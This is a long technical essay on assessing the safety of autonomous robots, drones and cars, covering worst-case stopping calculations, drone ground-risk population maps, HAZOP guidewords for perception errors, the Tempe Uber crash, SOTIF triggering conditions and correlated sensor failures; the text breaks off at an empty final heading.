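Pandey and colleagues make an arithmetic error in a worst-case calculation in their parcel depot analysis. They base the vans' 3-second limit for a lost or delayed radio link on a top speed of 15 mph and an on-board sensing range of 10 metres, and state that a van covers 10 metres in 3 seconds at that speed. At 15 mph, which is 6.7 m/s, a van covers 10 metres in 1.5 seconds and about 20 metres in 3 seconds.

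A timeout of 1.5 seconds would still be too long, because the van would use up the whole 10 metres before it began to brake. The budget has to include braking and reaction as well:

timeout = (d − v²/(2a))/v − t

With the same reaction time and braking as before, the limits are:

| Speed | Distance covered in 3 s | Braking distance | Longest timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 6.7 m | 0.8 m | 3.6 s |
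| 10 mph | 13.4 m | 3.3 m | 1.0 s |
| 15 mph | 20.1 m | 7.5 m | None |

At 15 mph, the van needs 10.8 metres to stop even if it detects the lost link immediately, so no timeout is short enough. If it could brake twice as hard, at 6 m/s², the timeout could be at most 0.4 seconds. At ten messages a second, the van would then stop after four missed messages, which would cause many needless stops in a depot with patchy radio coverage. Driving more slowly may be better, since the original 3-second timeout would be short enough at about 5.7 mph.

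A van's own obstacle detection should still work when the radio fails, so the error does not mean that the van travels 20 metres without detecting obstacles. But that detection has the same 10-metre range. When defining their speed ranges, Pandey and colleagues put the stopping distance above 10 metres for any speed over 10 mph, so by their figures a van at 15 mph cannot detect an obstacle far enough ahead to stop in time.

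JARUS calls it "critical" to validate the assumptions in a SORA assessment, and the depot example suggests two ways to do this. One is to record the reasoning behind each number. Pandey and colleagues printed the speed and the range, so a reader can find the timing error with a single multiplication. If they had printed only "3 seconds", it would have looked plausible. The other is to check that each quantity has the same value wherever it appears. The top speed is 15 mph in the timeout calculation but 25 mph in the hazard ratings, and at 25 mph a van covers more than 33 metres in 3 seconds.

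### The case for assuming the worst

To set the timeout, an analyst needs to know whether the van can stop if the radio link fails, but not how often the link fails. This is a great advantage for a new machine with no operating record. It also makes the analysis easy to audit, because a reviewer can compare two distances instead of judging a chain of estimated probabilities.

EASA made a similar argument when it consulted on its crash-area guidelines. The FAA recommended crashing drones in various failure modes and measuring the results. EASA replied that such tests would also require many assumptions about the probability of each failure, the speed and the altitude. It added that some simplification was unavoidable. In reply to another comment, it explained that conservative assumptions cover the vast majority of outcomes without a separate adaptation for every case.

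The consultation also exposed a weakness of the approach, which depends on someone imagining the worst case first. EASA's model for multirotors described a complete loss of power. The FAA objected that this was unlikely to be the worst crash. A drone that loses some rotors and tries to stay level with the others is still under power, so it can hit the ground with more energy, and the FAA considered this failure much more likely. In the draft formula, doubling the impact energy enlarges the critical area by only about 15%, so the energy alone would not change the result much. The FAA's point that the drone would follow an erratic path is harder to dismiss, because the model describes a simple fall.

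The worst-case assumption that a worker steps out at 5 metres has the same weakness, because it is no longer the worst case once someone finds a person whom the detector reports only at 3 metres.

### When worst cases pile up

Pessimistic assumptions can also make an analysis less useful. If analysts choose S3, E4 and C3 whenever they are in doubt, every doubtful event is rated ASIL D. A robot that might roll over someone's foot then gets the same level as one that might run down a child, and the team can no longer use the ratings to decide where to focus its effort.

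Aerodron, which commented on EASA's draft, found an example of this in the crash model. The model gave a critical area of 10.47 square metres for two drones with a wingspan of 1.01 metres, although one weighed 1.5 kg and flew at 15.5 m/s and the other weighed 0.1 kg and flew at 1 m/s. When the first drone was made one centimetre narrower, its critical area fell to 5.12 square metres. EASA acknowledged that the model's jumps were a limitation.

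Stacking worst cases has a similar effect on the stopping distance. If an analyst assumes a detection range of 5 metres, a slow reaction of 0.8 seconds and weak braking of 1.5 m/s², the highest safe speed falls from 6.4 to 2.9 m/s. If each of these values applies independently on 5% of trips, all three coincide on only one trip in 8,000, and the speed limit may be needlessly strict. But rain could cause all three by blurring the camera image, making the software wait for more images before it reports a person, and making the ground slippery. They could then coincide on as many as one trip in 20. To judge whether a stack of worst cases is excessive, an analyst needs to know which of them tend to occur together.

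A sensible compromise is to use the pessimistic value by default and replace it when evidence supports a less pessimistic one. In EASA's draft, a drone 3.4 metres across falls by default into the 8-metre column of the ground risk table. If its operator calculates a critical area of 74 square metres, which is below the limit of 80 for the 3-metre column, the operator may use the 3-metre column instead, which lowers the ground risk class by one.

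### The dispute over population maps

Cernan, Denele and Markert, from the consultancy Egis and the drone operator FlyingBasket, argue that SORA 2.5 exaggerates the risk in thinly populated areas. For flights up to 500 feet, SORA recommends a population map with squares 200 metres wide. If one house with four residents stands in an otherwise empty square kilometre, a map with 1-kilometre squares gives a density of 4 people per square kilometre. On the finer map, the square containing the house covers only 0.04 square kilometres, so its density is 100 people per square kilometre. SORA uses the highest density in the flight area, so the finer map gives a higher density for a flight near the house, even though the population is the same.

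In the main example, a house with five residents produces a density of 125 people per km², but SORA describes such an area as "lightly populated", which corresponds to fewer than 50. The higher density moves a drone in the 3-metre column from SAIL III to SAIL IV, so in the EU a designer's declaration is no longer enough.

Cernan and colleagues accept that small squares have an advantage, because a large square counts people who live up to a kilometre from the flight area. They propose averaging each of the most crowded squares with its eight neighbours and lowering the class by one if the average falls into a lower band. If the neighbours are empty, the 125 becomes 14. They want averaging to be optional because a crowded neighbour can also raise the average, as in their second example. But operators would then average only when it helped them, which would lower ratings overall.

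The regulators have kept the highest value. The UK CAA does not want local concentrations of people to be "averaged out". Under EASA's rules, authorities smooth any finer map to the recommended grid, so a map with 100-metre squares cannot raise the density at the four-person house to 400 people per square kilometre. Operators who find inaccuracies in the map can submit better data, such as satellite images or a site inspection. Better data does not help in the example of the five residents, because the map correctly shows that five people live there.

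Which side is right depends on the flight. In an earlier study, Cernan and colleagues drew circles with a radius of 191 metres to represent where a failing drone might come down. Such a circle covers 0.115 square kilometres, nearly three squares of the map. Five people inside it make a density of 44 people per square kilometre, just below the limit of 50. The lower class is therefore narrowly defensible for a drone that passes over the area and could fail anywhere. A drone that hovers over the house to deliver a parcel spends its time where the people are, so the higher density is right for that flight, but the proposed averaging would treat both flights alike.

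Population maps can also underestimate the risk because they rely on census data, which EASA considers reliable mainly when people are at home. Factories, parks and beaches may look empty at midday, so EASA lets authorities assign them a high but credible density. An operator who shows that few people are present, for example on a beach in winter, can then claim a larger reduction than usual. Roads and railways get no assigned value. EASA acknowledges that they can be crowded but decided that requiring a check at every crossing would be too conservative. The operator must still stay within the authorised density, but the map may put a drone over a traffic jam in a lower risk class than a drone over a field with one farmhouse.

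## Analysing perception errors and the conditions that trigger them

If designers assume that a detector won't report people until they are 5 metres away, they have to limit the robot's speed accordingly, but they still need to know which people it reports late and under what conditions. They can start from the machine's world model and ask how each part could be wrong and what the machine would then do. They can also start from the surroundings and look for conditions, such as glare or an unusual posture, that expose a weakness in the design.

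### Guidewords for the world model

NHTSA's steer-by-wire analysts applied guidewords to quantities such as steering torque, a single number that can be too high, too low or missing. A world model can be wrong in more ways because it contains many objects, each with a type, a position and a motion. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, therefore went back to the eleven guidewords of the original HAZOP method, which came from the chemical industry. They dropped "before" and "after" because the order in which a system identifies objects matters less than what ends up in the world model. They added "intermittent", which makes ten:

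| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No or not | Misses a relevant element | A pedestrian behind a tree is missing |
| More | Reports several elements too many | Joints in the concrete appear as taxiway lines |
| Less | Misses several elements | A group of five people appears as three |
| As well as | Reports an element that is not there | A cloud appears as a crossing truck |
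| Part of | Misses an element that is there | One of two overlapping pedestrians is missing |
| Other than, instead | Classifies an element wrongly | The moon appears as an amber traffic light |
| Reverse | Gets the sign of a value wrong | Someone walking away appears to approach |
| Early | Identifies an object earlier than necessary | A robot stops for someone who is still far away |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour | A robot has no room left to brake |
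| Intermittent | Finds an object in some images only, or keeps changing its class | A washing line appears and disappears |

The taxiway, cloud and moon examples come from real systems. The guidewords "no", "less" and "part of" overlap because they all describe false negatives, and Molloy and McDermid accept that the list may get shorter with experience. "Late" and "intermittent" are the most useful additions to a simple division into false negatives and false positives, because a detector can find a person in most images and still find them too late.

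Molloy and McDermid divide an autonomous machine into parts that sense, understand, decide and act. They analyse the information that passes from "understand" to "decide", because the deciding part has no other source to check it against. They call a world model that differs significantly from reality a "hazardous internal system state". Small differences don't count, since every world model lags slightly behind events and every sensor has limited resolution. This approach also lets analysts describe an error without knowing which of a trained model's many internal numbers produced it.

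### Three entries for a landing drone

The analysis table has nine columns. Here they run down the page, filled in with invented entries for a drone that chooses its own landing spot:

| Column | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Choose a landing spot | Choose a landing spot | Choose a landing spot |
| Parameter | People on the ground | Type of surface | Obstacles above the spot |
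| Guideword | Not | Other than | Intermittent |
| Deviation | A child sitting on the lawn is missing | A glass conservatory roof appears as paving | A washing line appears in some images only |
| Hazard | The drone lands on an occupied spot | The drone lands on a surface that cannot carry it | The drone resumes its descent whenever the line disappears |
| Situation | Garden at twilight | Houses in bright sun | Garden in a light wind |
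| Consequences | The rotors injure the child | Glass falls on people below | The line catches a rotor and the drone falls on someone |
| Causes | Few training images show seated children from above | Reflections hide the room below | The line is about one pixel wide |
| Derived safety requirement | Below 5 metres, the drone descends only if a thermal camera also finds nobody | The drone rejects any spot more than 0.5 metres above the surrounding ground | The world model keeps an obstacle for 10 seconds after the last detection |

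The height rule is the strongest of the three requirements. It needs only a distance measurement, and it also rejects car roofs, garden tables and trampolines without anyone having to list them. The thermal camera may fail on a hot day, when the ground is as warm as a child. Keeping obstacles for 10 seconds would also let a passing bird block the landing for that long.

Not every deviation is hazardous; the car that mistook a cloud for a truck would probably have stopped detecting a truck as it drove on. Molloy and McDermid therefore analyse each function within a described scenario, and only after the designers have chosen the sensors and the kind of trained model. When two guidewords lead to the same deviation, the analysts note this and move on, which keeps the table manageable.

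The "causes" column is the method's weak point. Molloy and McDermid's own tables for a car that keeps itself centred in its lane repeatedly list "incorrect interpretation of camera data" as a cause. This is true but doesn't help a tester decide which images to collect.

### A checklist of difficult images

In *CV-HAZOP*, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied guidewords to everything that affects an image before it reaches the software, including the light source, air, objects, lens and electronics. They described these factors with 52 parameters and used 17 guidewords, which gave 884 combinations. Some combinations had several meanings, and after a year's work the team had 947 entries. One entry describes a reflecting object so close to the camera that the software mistakes the mirrored scene for a real one. By 2023, the checklist had grown to more than 1,000 entries (Zendel, *Test Data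 for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*, 2023).

The checklist mainly serves to measure which hazards a set of test images covers. Six experts reviewed it for stereo vision, which calculates depth from two cameras, and found 289 entries relevant. They then searched three widely used sets of test images for examples of these hazards. One set contained 76 of the 289 (26%), and the other two contained 57 and 34.

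To check that the hazards matter, Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on these images and compared error rates in the areas the experts had marked to those across the whole images. The error rate was 5% to 123% higher in the marked areas in all 18 comparisons. Results for the largest set were erratic because it lacked reliable depth measurements in many of the difficult areas. The experiment supports the experts' judgement about the hazards they found, but it can't reveal hazards missing from the checklist.

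A drone team could use the list in the same way. If the entry on reflections applies to glass roofs and the test set has no pictures of them, the team knows to take some next.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and an operator sat at the wheel to supervise it. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified Herzberg and where it expected her to go:

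| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
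| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions to predict her path. It then treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along a lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because of concerns about false alarms. The software was also designed to brake at full strength only if that would prevent the collision entirely. The operator, who had been looking down for about five of the last six seconds, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

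Three of the guidewords fit. "Other than" describes the wrong classifications, and "intermittent" describes the changes between them. "Late" describes the recognition that Herzberg was in the car's path, but not her detection, because the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. Molloy and McDermid write that the car identified her as a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before the impact, but the NTSB found that it never did.

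The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. Stopping would have taken about 27 metres, even if the brakes had immediately reached the software's limit of 7 m/s². At 2.6 seconds before the collision, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in roughly 42 metres, including the time its software needed to build up braking gradually. By then, it had been detecting Herzberg for three seconds, long enough to detect that something was crossing the road.

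The changing labels alone would not have prevented the car from stopping. If the tracking software had kept her earlier positions when the label changed, it could have predicted her path whatever label it gave her. No perception guideword refers directly to the choice to discard those positions. An analyst would find it only by asking, under "intermittent", what the prediction software does when a label changes, or by listing "earlier positions" as a parameter and applying "not" to it. Molloy and McDermid similarly conclude from the crash that analysts need to understand the system's design to judge whether a deviation is hazardous. Uber later changed the software to keep the positions after a reclassification and to brake even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision.

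The car's driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

### From insufficiency to hazardous behaviour

Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, examined more than 2,500 cases from California's 2021 reports in which a human took over from automated driving. Shortcomings in the system's design or performance caused five times as many takeovers as faults did. Because the companies' reports were often ambiguous, Fu and colleagues also watched 32 videos of road tests. They found 71 situations in which the software's output was wrong, and judged that 62 could have become dangerous if the driver or other road users had acted differently.

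They sorted the wrong outputs into 16 types. Eight concern the world model, including a wrong map and a wrong estimate of the vehicle's own position. An analyst who applies guidewords only to surrounding objects would miss these two errors.

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, calls the underlying shortcomings functional insufficiencies. A specification insufficiency is a gap in the designers' requirements, while a performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do. The Tempe car had both because its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk, and its classification was unstable.

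An insufficiency can remain harmless for years until a triggering condition activates it. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions*, give an example that shows the whole chain:

1. **Functional insufficiency:** a car's radar has too narrow a field of view for bends.
2. **Triggering condition:** a slower vehicle is ahead in the same lane on a bend.
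3. **Wrong output:** the radar detects the vehicle late.
4. **Hazardous behaviour:** the car brakes too late.
5. **Harm:** it hits the vehicle in front.

On a straight road, the same radar works well. The standard accordingly sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. For the landing drone, the four areas might contain:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
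|---|---|---|
| Known | The drone lands on an empty lawn at noon | In tests, the drone misses a washing line in low sun |
| Unknown | The drone avoids a garden statue, which nobody had considered | The drone would land on a glass roof, but nobody has tried one |

Developers try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous areas. Testing and field reports turn unknown scenarios into known ones, and a better design or a narrower ODD makes known hazardous scenarios safe. Developers cannot measure the unknown hazardous area directly, and a long driving record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Uber's cars, for example, had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash.

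### Searching for triggering conditions

ISO 21448 suggests methods for finding triggering conditions, such as studying the requirements, the system's architecture, boundary values and field experience. Conrad and Schildbach tried several of them on software that plans a car's path, assuming perception was perfect. They found conditions such as an object falling from a bridge and vehicles reversing in a traffic jam. Different methods sometimes led to the same condition.

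Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, set out a complete workflow and applied it to a robot. SPIDER is a mobile test platform with a laser scanner at each corner. Its software combines the measurements into a grid of occupied and free space, and triggers an emergency brake when an object comes too close. The workflow has seven steps:

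1. Describe the function and its technical limits.
2. Define the ODD, here a one-way road with a stationary object at the end, dry asphalt and clear weather.
3. List possible triggering conditions. The team built a database that branches from broad categories to specific ones, for example from environment to weather to snow to heavy snow.
4. Add one condition at a time to the ODD to create a scenario.
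5. Identify the hazards, which for SPIDER are hitting an obstacle and braking for one that does not exist.
6. Discuss with the developers how each condition affects sensing, interpretation, decision and movement.
7. Test the scenarios, compare the results with normal conditions, and change the design where necessary.

Three entries from the team's worksheet show the result:

| Triggering condition | Effect | Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Suggested measure |
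|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | The scanners' range falls | Collision | S2 | E1 | Add radar |
| Heavy fog | Fog particles appear as objects | Needless emergency braking | S1 | E2 | Improve detection and add other sensors |
| Heavy rain | The robot takes longer to stop | Collision | S2 | E1 | Detect rain and keep a greater distance |

The team assumed controllability C3 throughout. Under ISO 26262, each row would add up to 6 and be rated QM. The SOTIF workflow does not use ASILs, so each condition still gets a test and a suggested measure.

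The rain entry can be checked with numbers. SPIDER travels at up to 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), takes 1 second to respond and brakes at 5 m/s². The team's formula for the minimum distance assumes that the robot may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² while it is responding:

d = 13.9 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² + (13.9 + 2 × 1)²/(2 × 5) ≈ 40 metres

Suppose wet asphalt reduces the braking to 3 m/s². Even if the robot held a constant 50 km/h before braking, it would need 46 metres to stop and would hit the object at about 6 m/s. Perfectly working scanners would not prevent the collision, because the emergency brake would still engage too late.

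Adding one condition at a time makes it easier to identify the cause of a hazard, but it misses hazards that need two conditions at once, such as when snow reduces both the scanners' range and the robot's grip on the road. Weather is an obvious choice of condition for SPIDER because its perception is simple, and its emergency brake has to detect an object but not identify it. For a trained detector, the database would also need branches for clothing, posture, viewing angle and anything else that changes how a person looks.

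### When repeated errors become dangerous

Whether a perception error causes harm can depend on how long it lasts, which a list of triggering conditions does not show. If a detector misses an obstacle in a single image, the vehicle can make up for the lost time by braking harder, but if the detector keeps missing it, eventually no braking is enough. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) therefore presents an error model, STEAM, that describes sequences of errors and groups the dangerous ones into "hazardous error patterns". One such pattern could be any approach to an obstacle in which the missed detections add up to more than a certain time, whether or not they are consecutive.

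A ground robot shows why the sequence matters. Suppose it drives at 4.2 m/s and needs 5 metres to stop, including its reaction time. A person comes into the detector's range at 10 metres, and the detector processes ten images a second. The robot covers the spare 5 metres in 1.2 seconds, so the detector has 12 images in which to find the person, and one detection is enough. Now suppose it misses people in 10% of images:

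- If each miss is independent, the chance of missing the person in all 12 images is 0.1¹², or one in a trillion.
- If the detector always misses one person in ten, perhaps because they are crouching, and always finds the others, the chance is one in ten.

The error rate per image is the same in both cases. Real detectors fall between the two because consecutive images of the same person look much alike. A developer who reports only the rate per image omits the figure that matters most for safety.

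STEAM also sorts the conditions in a scenario by what they affect. For a car with a camera, the result looks like this:

| | Affects whether the behaviour causes harm | Does not affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Affects what the camera records | An obstacle in the lane | The obstacle's colour |
| Does not affect what the camera records | Grip on the road | Everything else, which analysts can ignore |

Analysts can first use only the conditions in the left-hand column to work out which behaviour would be dangerous, then add details such as colour when they look for causes. In STEAM, a triggering condition must affect the system's input. Expósito Jiménez and colleagues use the term more broadly, since their rain entry concerns the robot's grip on the road. Two teams' lists of triggering conditions may therefore not be comparable.

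The accompanying method, MoSAFE, works backwards from the hazardous behaviour. Engineers model the vehicle and its surroundings, insert deviations such as interrupted braking, and identify which ones end in a collision. They then derive which patterns of perception error could produce those deviations, and set a maximum rate for each pattern. This takes more work than filling in a guideword table, but it traces errors through prediction and planning as well as perception. In Tempe, engineers would have had to model what the prediction software did after each change of label, and the method would have exposed the problem only if that model had included the discarded positions.

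### From cars to robots and drones

ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, but the chain of causes it describes isn't specific to roads. The SPIDER study applied the standard directly to a ground robot, but covered only one function and a stationary obstacle on a simple road. The standard's supporting material needs more adaptation. SPIDER's database drew on the standard's classification of conditions, which suits a machine that drives on asphalt, but a landing drone has to detect people from above, often from little more than a head and shoulders, and assess surfaces that no car would drive on.

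False positives can also be more serious for a drone. In the SPIDER worksheet, braking for fog is less severe than hitting an obstacle, because a robot that stops needlessly usually comes to no harm. But a drone that keeps detecting obstacles that aren't there cannot land. With six minutes of battery left and 40 seconds spent on each rejected spot, it can reject nine before it has to come down somewhere. A long run of false positives is therefore a hazardous error pattern in itself for a drone.

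SORA does not require a list of the perception errors that could endanger people. SOTIF could complement it, because a search for triggering conditions would reveal some of these errors.

### Rating the limitations of neural networks

Instead of looking for individual conditions, analysts can rate the general weaknesses of the technology. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, did this for neural networks that interpret camera images in automated cars. They combined HARA with its counterpart in car cybersecurity, threat analysis and risk assessment, which rates how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. These are the results of the threat analysis:

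| Limitation | Meaning | Example of an attack | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The network fails on inputs unlike its training data | Someone puts an unfamiliar object in front of the car | High |
| Poor robustness | Small changes to the input cause errors | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | High |
| Poor efficiency | The network needs a lot of computing power and may respond late | Flickering lights slow it down | Medium or low |
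| Poor explainability | Engineers cannot trace why it produced an output | An attacker causes errors that leave no trace | Medium |
| Poor plausibility | It is confident about physically impossible results | Someone presents an object with an unrealistic shape | Medium |

Pavlitska and colleagues give poor generalisation and poor robustness the highest risk ratings. Both can also cause accidents without an attacker, for example when a car meets an unfamiliar object by chance, but the ratings do not measure how often that happens. The team acknowledges that it assigned the ratings by its own judgement, without incident data or a wider panel of experts.

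The ranking is a reasonable guide to what to research and test first. It is less useful for designing a particular machine, because "poor generalisation" covers the seated child, the glass roof and every other input missing from the training data.

Some of the ratings would also change for a robot. In the study's HARA, implausible outputs such as false obstacles are rated C2 for controllability because a driver may be able to regain control. For a pavement robot, the rating would normally be C3.

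## Why the failures of learned perception cannot all be listed

NHTSA's analysts could list 138 malfunctions of a steer-by-wire system because they knew what each of its 24 functions should do. If the wheels should turn by five degrees, they can turn too far, too little, the wrong way or not at all. For a detector, the same method gives "misses a person". That entry is reasonable, but the designer also needs to know which people the detector will miss and when, and those cases cannot all be listed.

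### An early comparison with ISO 26262

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) searched the ten parts of the standard's first edition for requirements that would have to change if a trained model replaced hand-written code. They found problems in five areas: the kinds of hazard, the kinds of fault, the use of training data in place of a specification, systems in which a single model turns camera images into steering commands, and the software techniques the standard specifies.

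The standard had 75 techniques. Of these, 34 applied to individual units of software, and about 40% of those 34 made no sense for a trained model. One of the techniques that made no sense forbade using the same variable name for two purposes. This rule helps people read a program, but a neural network has no named variables. Other techniques, such as testing boundary values, work on any software because they use only its inputs and outputs.

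Salay and colleagues suggested that the standard state the purpose of each technique, such as making software easier to understand, and let developers choose how to achieve it. A committee could make that change, but the lack of a specification is harder to fix.

### No complete specification of "pedestrian"

Engineers can recognise a malfunction only if they know what correct behaviour is. ISO 26262 assumes that they specify that behaviour in full and check each stage of the design against the one before. "Identify pedestrians" is a clear top-level requirement, but the next level down would have to define which images contain a pedestrian, and nobody can write that rule. It would need to cover a man carrying a mattress that hides everything above his shins, a child on a scooter and a reflection in a shop window. In Tempe, the car's software switched its classification of a woman pushing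 a bicycle between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object".

Salay and colleagues, crediting earlier work by Spanfelner and others, suggest that perception functions may be "inherently unspecifiable" because people learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples. The set of training images used in place of a rule defining the category is always incomplete.

Partial rules are still possible. Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet (2.7 metres) tall, which lets software reject taller detections. Such a rule can remove false positives, but it can't find a person the detector missed, and it would wrongly reject a real person who exceeds the limit, such as a street performer on stilts.

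### Errors with no broken part

Asking how each part can fail, as in FMEA, doesn't reveal hazards that arise when every part works. Spivey (2024) reports tests of automatic emergency braking in which three 2023 cars each drove at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin crossing the road. The mannequin wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show how the body moves. IIHS, the insurers' research institute that ran the tests, concluded in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) that clothes that make people stand out to drivers may make them invisible to these systems. An analyst listing dangerous clothing would start with black and might never think of a road worker's reflective jacket.

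Errors of this kind also produce no symptom. A self-test can recognise the black image from a dead camera, but a detector that misses a person sends a normal-looking list with one object missing. Confidence scores are not a dependable warning either. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) point out in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that neural networks can be wrong with high confidence when conditions differ from those in training.

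### Errors that depend on the whole image

A steering motor has a handful of named failure modes, such as "stuck" or "reversed". A detector's failures are harder to name because they depend on many conditions at once. *PEM* (2023), which describes a way to simulate perception errors, lists position, the object's properties, objects blocking the view, and movement over time as factors that affect the result. Even properties that don't matter for driving decisions, such as colour and material, can be crucial. A mode such as "misses people in dark coats" would be too broad, because a detector might find a dark coat against snow at 12 metres and miss the same coat against a hedge when a parked van hides the wearer's legs. Fully describing the conditions for that miss would nearly amount to describing that one image, and even a coarse table of conditions for a delivery drone had 28,800 combinations.

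The analyst also cannot look up which properties the model relies on. Koopman and Widen give the example of a model trained on images with too few people in yellow, which might not recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person. Yellow clothing is easy to test once someone has thought of it, but an analyst would not get the idea from the model's design.

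Errors also depend on the preceding images. Suppose a detector misses a person in 1% of images and the robot is in danger if it misses the same person ten times in a row. The chance of that depends on how likely one miss is to lead to another:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Chance that a run of ten images contains only misses |
|---|---|
| 1% (independent misses) | 10⁻²⁰ |
| 50% | 0.002% |
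| 90% | 0.4% |
| 100% (fully dependent misses) | 1%, or 10⁻² |

In the middle rows, the first miss has a probability of 1%, and each of the next nine multiplies it by 0.5 or 0.9.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software forgets the vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. If each miss has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the probability of 14 misses in a row is about 0.25%, compared with 10⁻²⁸ if misses were independent.

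*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reports a set of simulations in which a car followed another vehicle. Detecting that vehicle more often prevented more collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the runs of missed detections had a much larger effect.

*The missing link* (2021) describes how a safety argument could deal with this. Developers would supply a "linking expression", a formula that uses the error rates for single images to put an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous sequence of errors. The formula can differ between conditions because rain, for example, may disturb many images in a row. The approach is sound, but developers can write a formula for rain only if they already know that rain matters.

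### Retraining changes the failures

Even a good list of a detector's failures would go out of date when the detector is retrained. Retraining can change weights throughout a model, whereas programmers who correct one line of ordinary code can usually trace which other parts use it. Salay and colleagues note that training can produce a different model even from the same data, which makes it difficult to reuse an earlier safety assessment.

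Suppose a detector misses 40 of the 4,000 people in a test set, and a retrained version misses only 30. The new version is better on average, but it may detect 22 of the 40 and miss 12 people whom the old one detected. If those 12 are mostly wheelchair users, the update has created a hazard that nobody had listed.

One way round the problem is to ignore causes and simply count failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e⁻ʳⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives rn ≈ 3, so after n hours without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

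r = 3/n

The swarm study's target for a single drone crash is a rate below one in 10 million hours. To show that it meets this target, a machine would have to run for 30 million hours, or about 3,400 years, without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 machines working ten hours a day would need a little over eight years, and a single failure would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. If the fleet gets a retrained model every month, each version has about 300,000 hours of operation, enough to show only that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours. The developers could pool the hours from several months, but they would then need to justify assuming that the versions behave alike.

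*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar where safety engineers and researchers discussed this method. Troubitsyna and colleagues warn that a manufacturer may argue that a crash does not count because the next software version has fixed the cause. The new version may have fixed it, but it has no operating record of its own. The seminar's alternative was to start with the confidence provided by a strong safety argument and update it with operating data. This requires fewer hours of operation, but the starting confidence rests partly on the analysis whose completeness is in doubt.

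### Backups that fail together

Engineers traditionally cope with an unreliable part by using two of them. Salay and colleagues recommended using several pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement would reveal an error. If each of two detectors misses one person in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same person one time in a million. If the second detector instead misses 5% of the people the first one misses, both miss the same person one time in 20,000, which is 50 times as often.

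Some overlap is likely, because two models may have learned from pictures of the same cities, and a van that hides a person from one camera may also hide them from the other. Troubitsyna and colleagues caution against claiming diversity without proof of "sufficient dissimilarity". Under the 3/n rule, direct proof of a shared-miss rate of one in a million would require three million encounters without a shared miss.

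Two pairs of drone crashes show how separate machines can share an error. On 16 December 2024, an Amazon delivery drone at a test range in Oregon cut its motors 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground in light rain. Four minutes later, a second drone did the same at 183 feet, according to The Star's *Amazon removed backup landing sensors before drone crashes* (2025). DroneDJ (2025) traces both crashes to a software change that had made the drones' laser sensors more sensitive. In the rain, the sensors wrongly indicated that the drones had landed.

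SupplyChainBrain's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* explains that the previous model had two metal switches underneath that closed on contact with the ground, and that it shut down only if two of its three sensors agreed. In the air, the two open switches would have outvoted the laser sensor. Rain affects lasers but does not press a switch, so the switches were a diverse backup, and the redesign removed them. The case concerns a height measurement and a software update, but the lesson about backups also applies to a retrained detector.

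The other pair flew into a crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025, in calm weather and daylight with 10 miles of visibility. Amazon's crew had scanned the area for obstacles at about 06:58, and workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. One drone hit the boom at 09:49, and a second hit the crane while its operator was assessing the first strike. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes the agency's records, has the full account, which does not establish whether the drones' sensors detected the boom. Amazon said there was no issue with the drones or their technology, according to AVBrief's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane*. If so, both drones hit the crane with every part working, because they depended on the same outdated scan.

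### Estimating how much is missing

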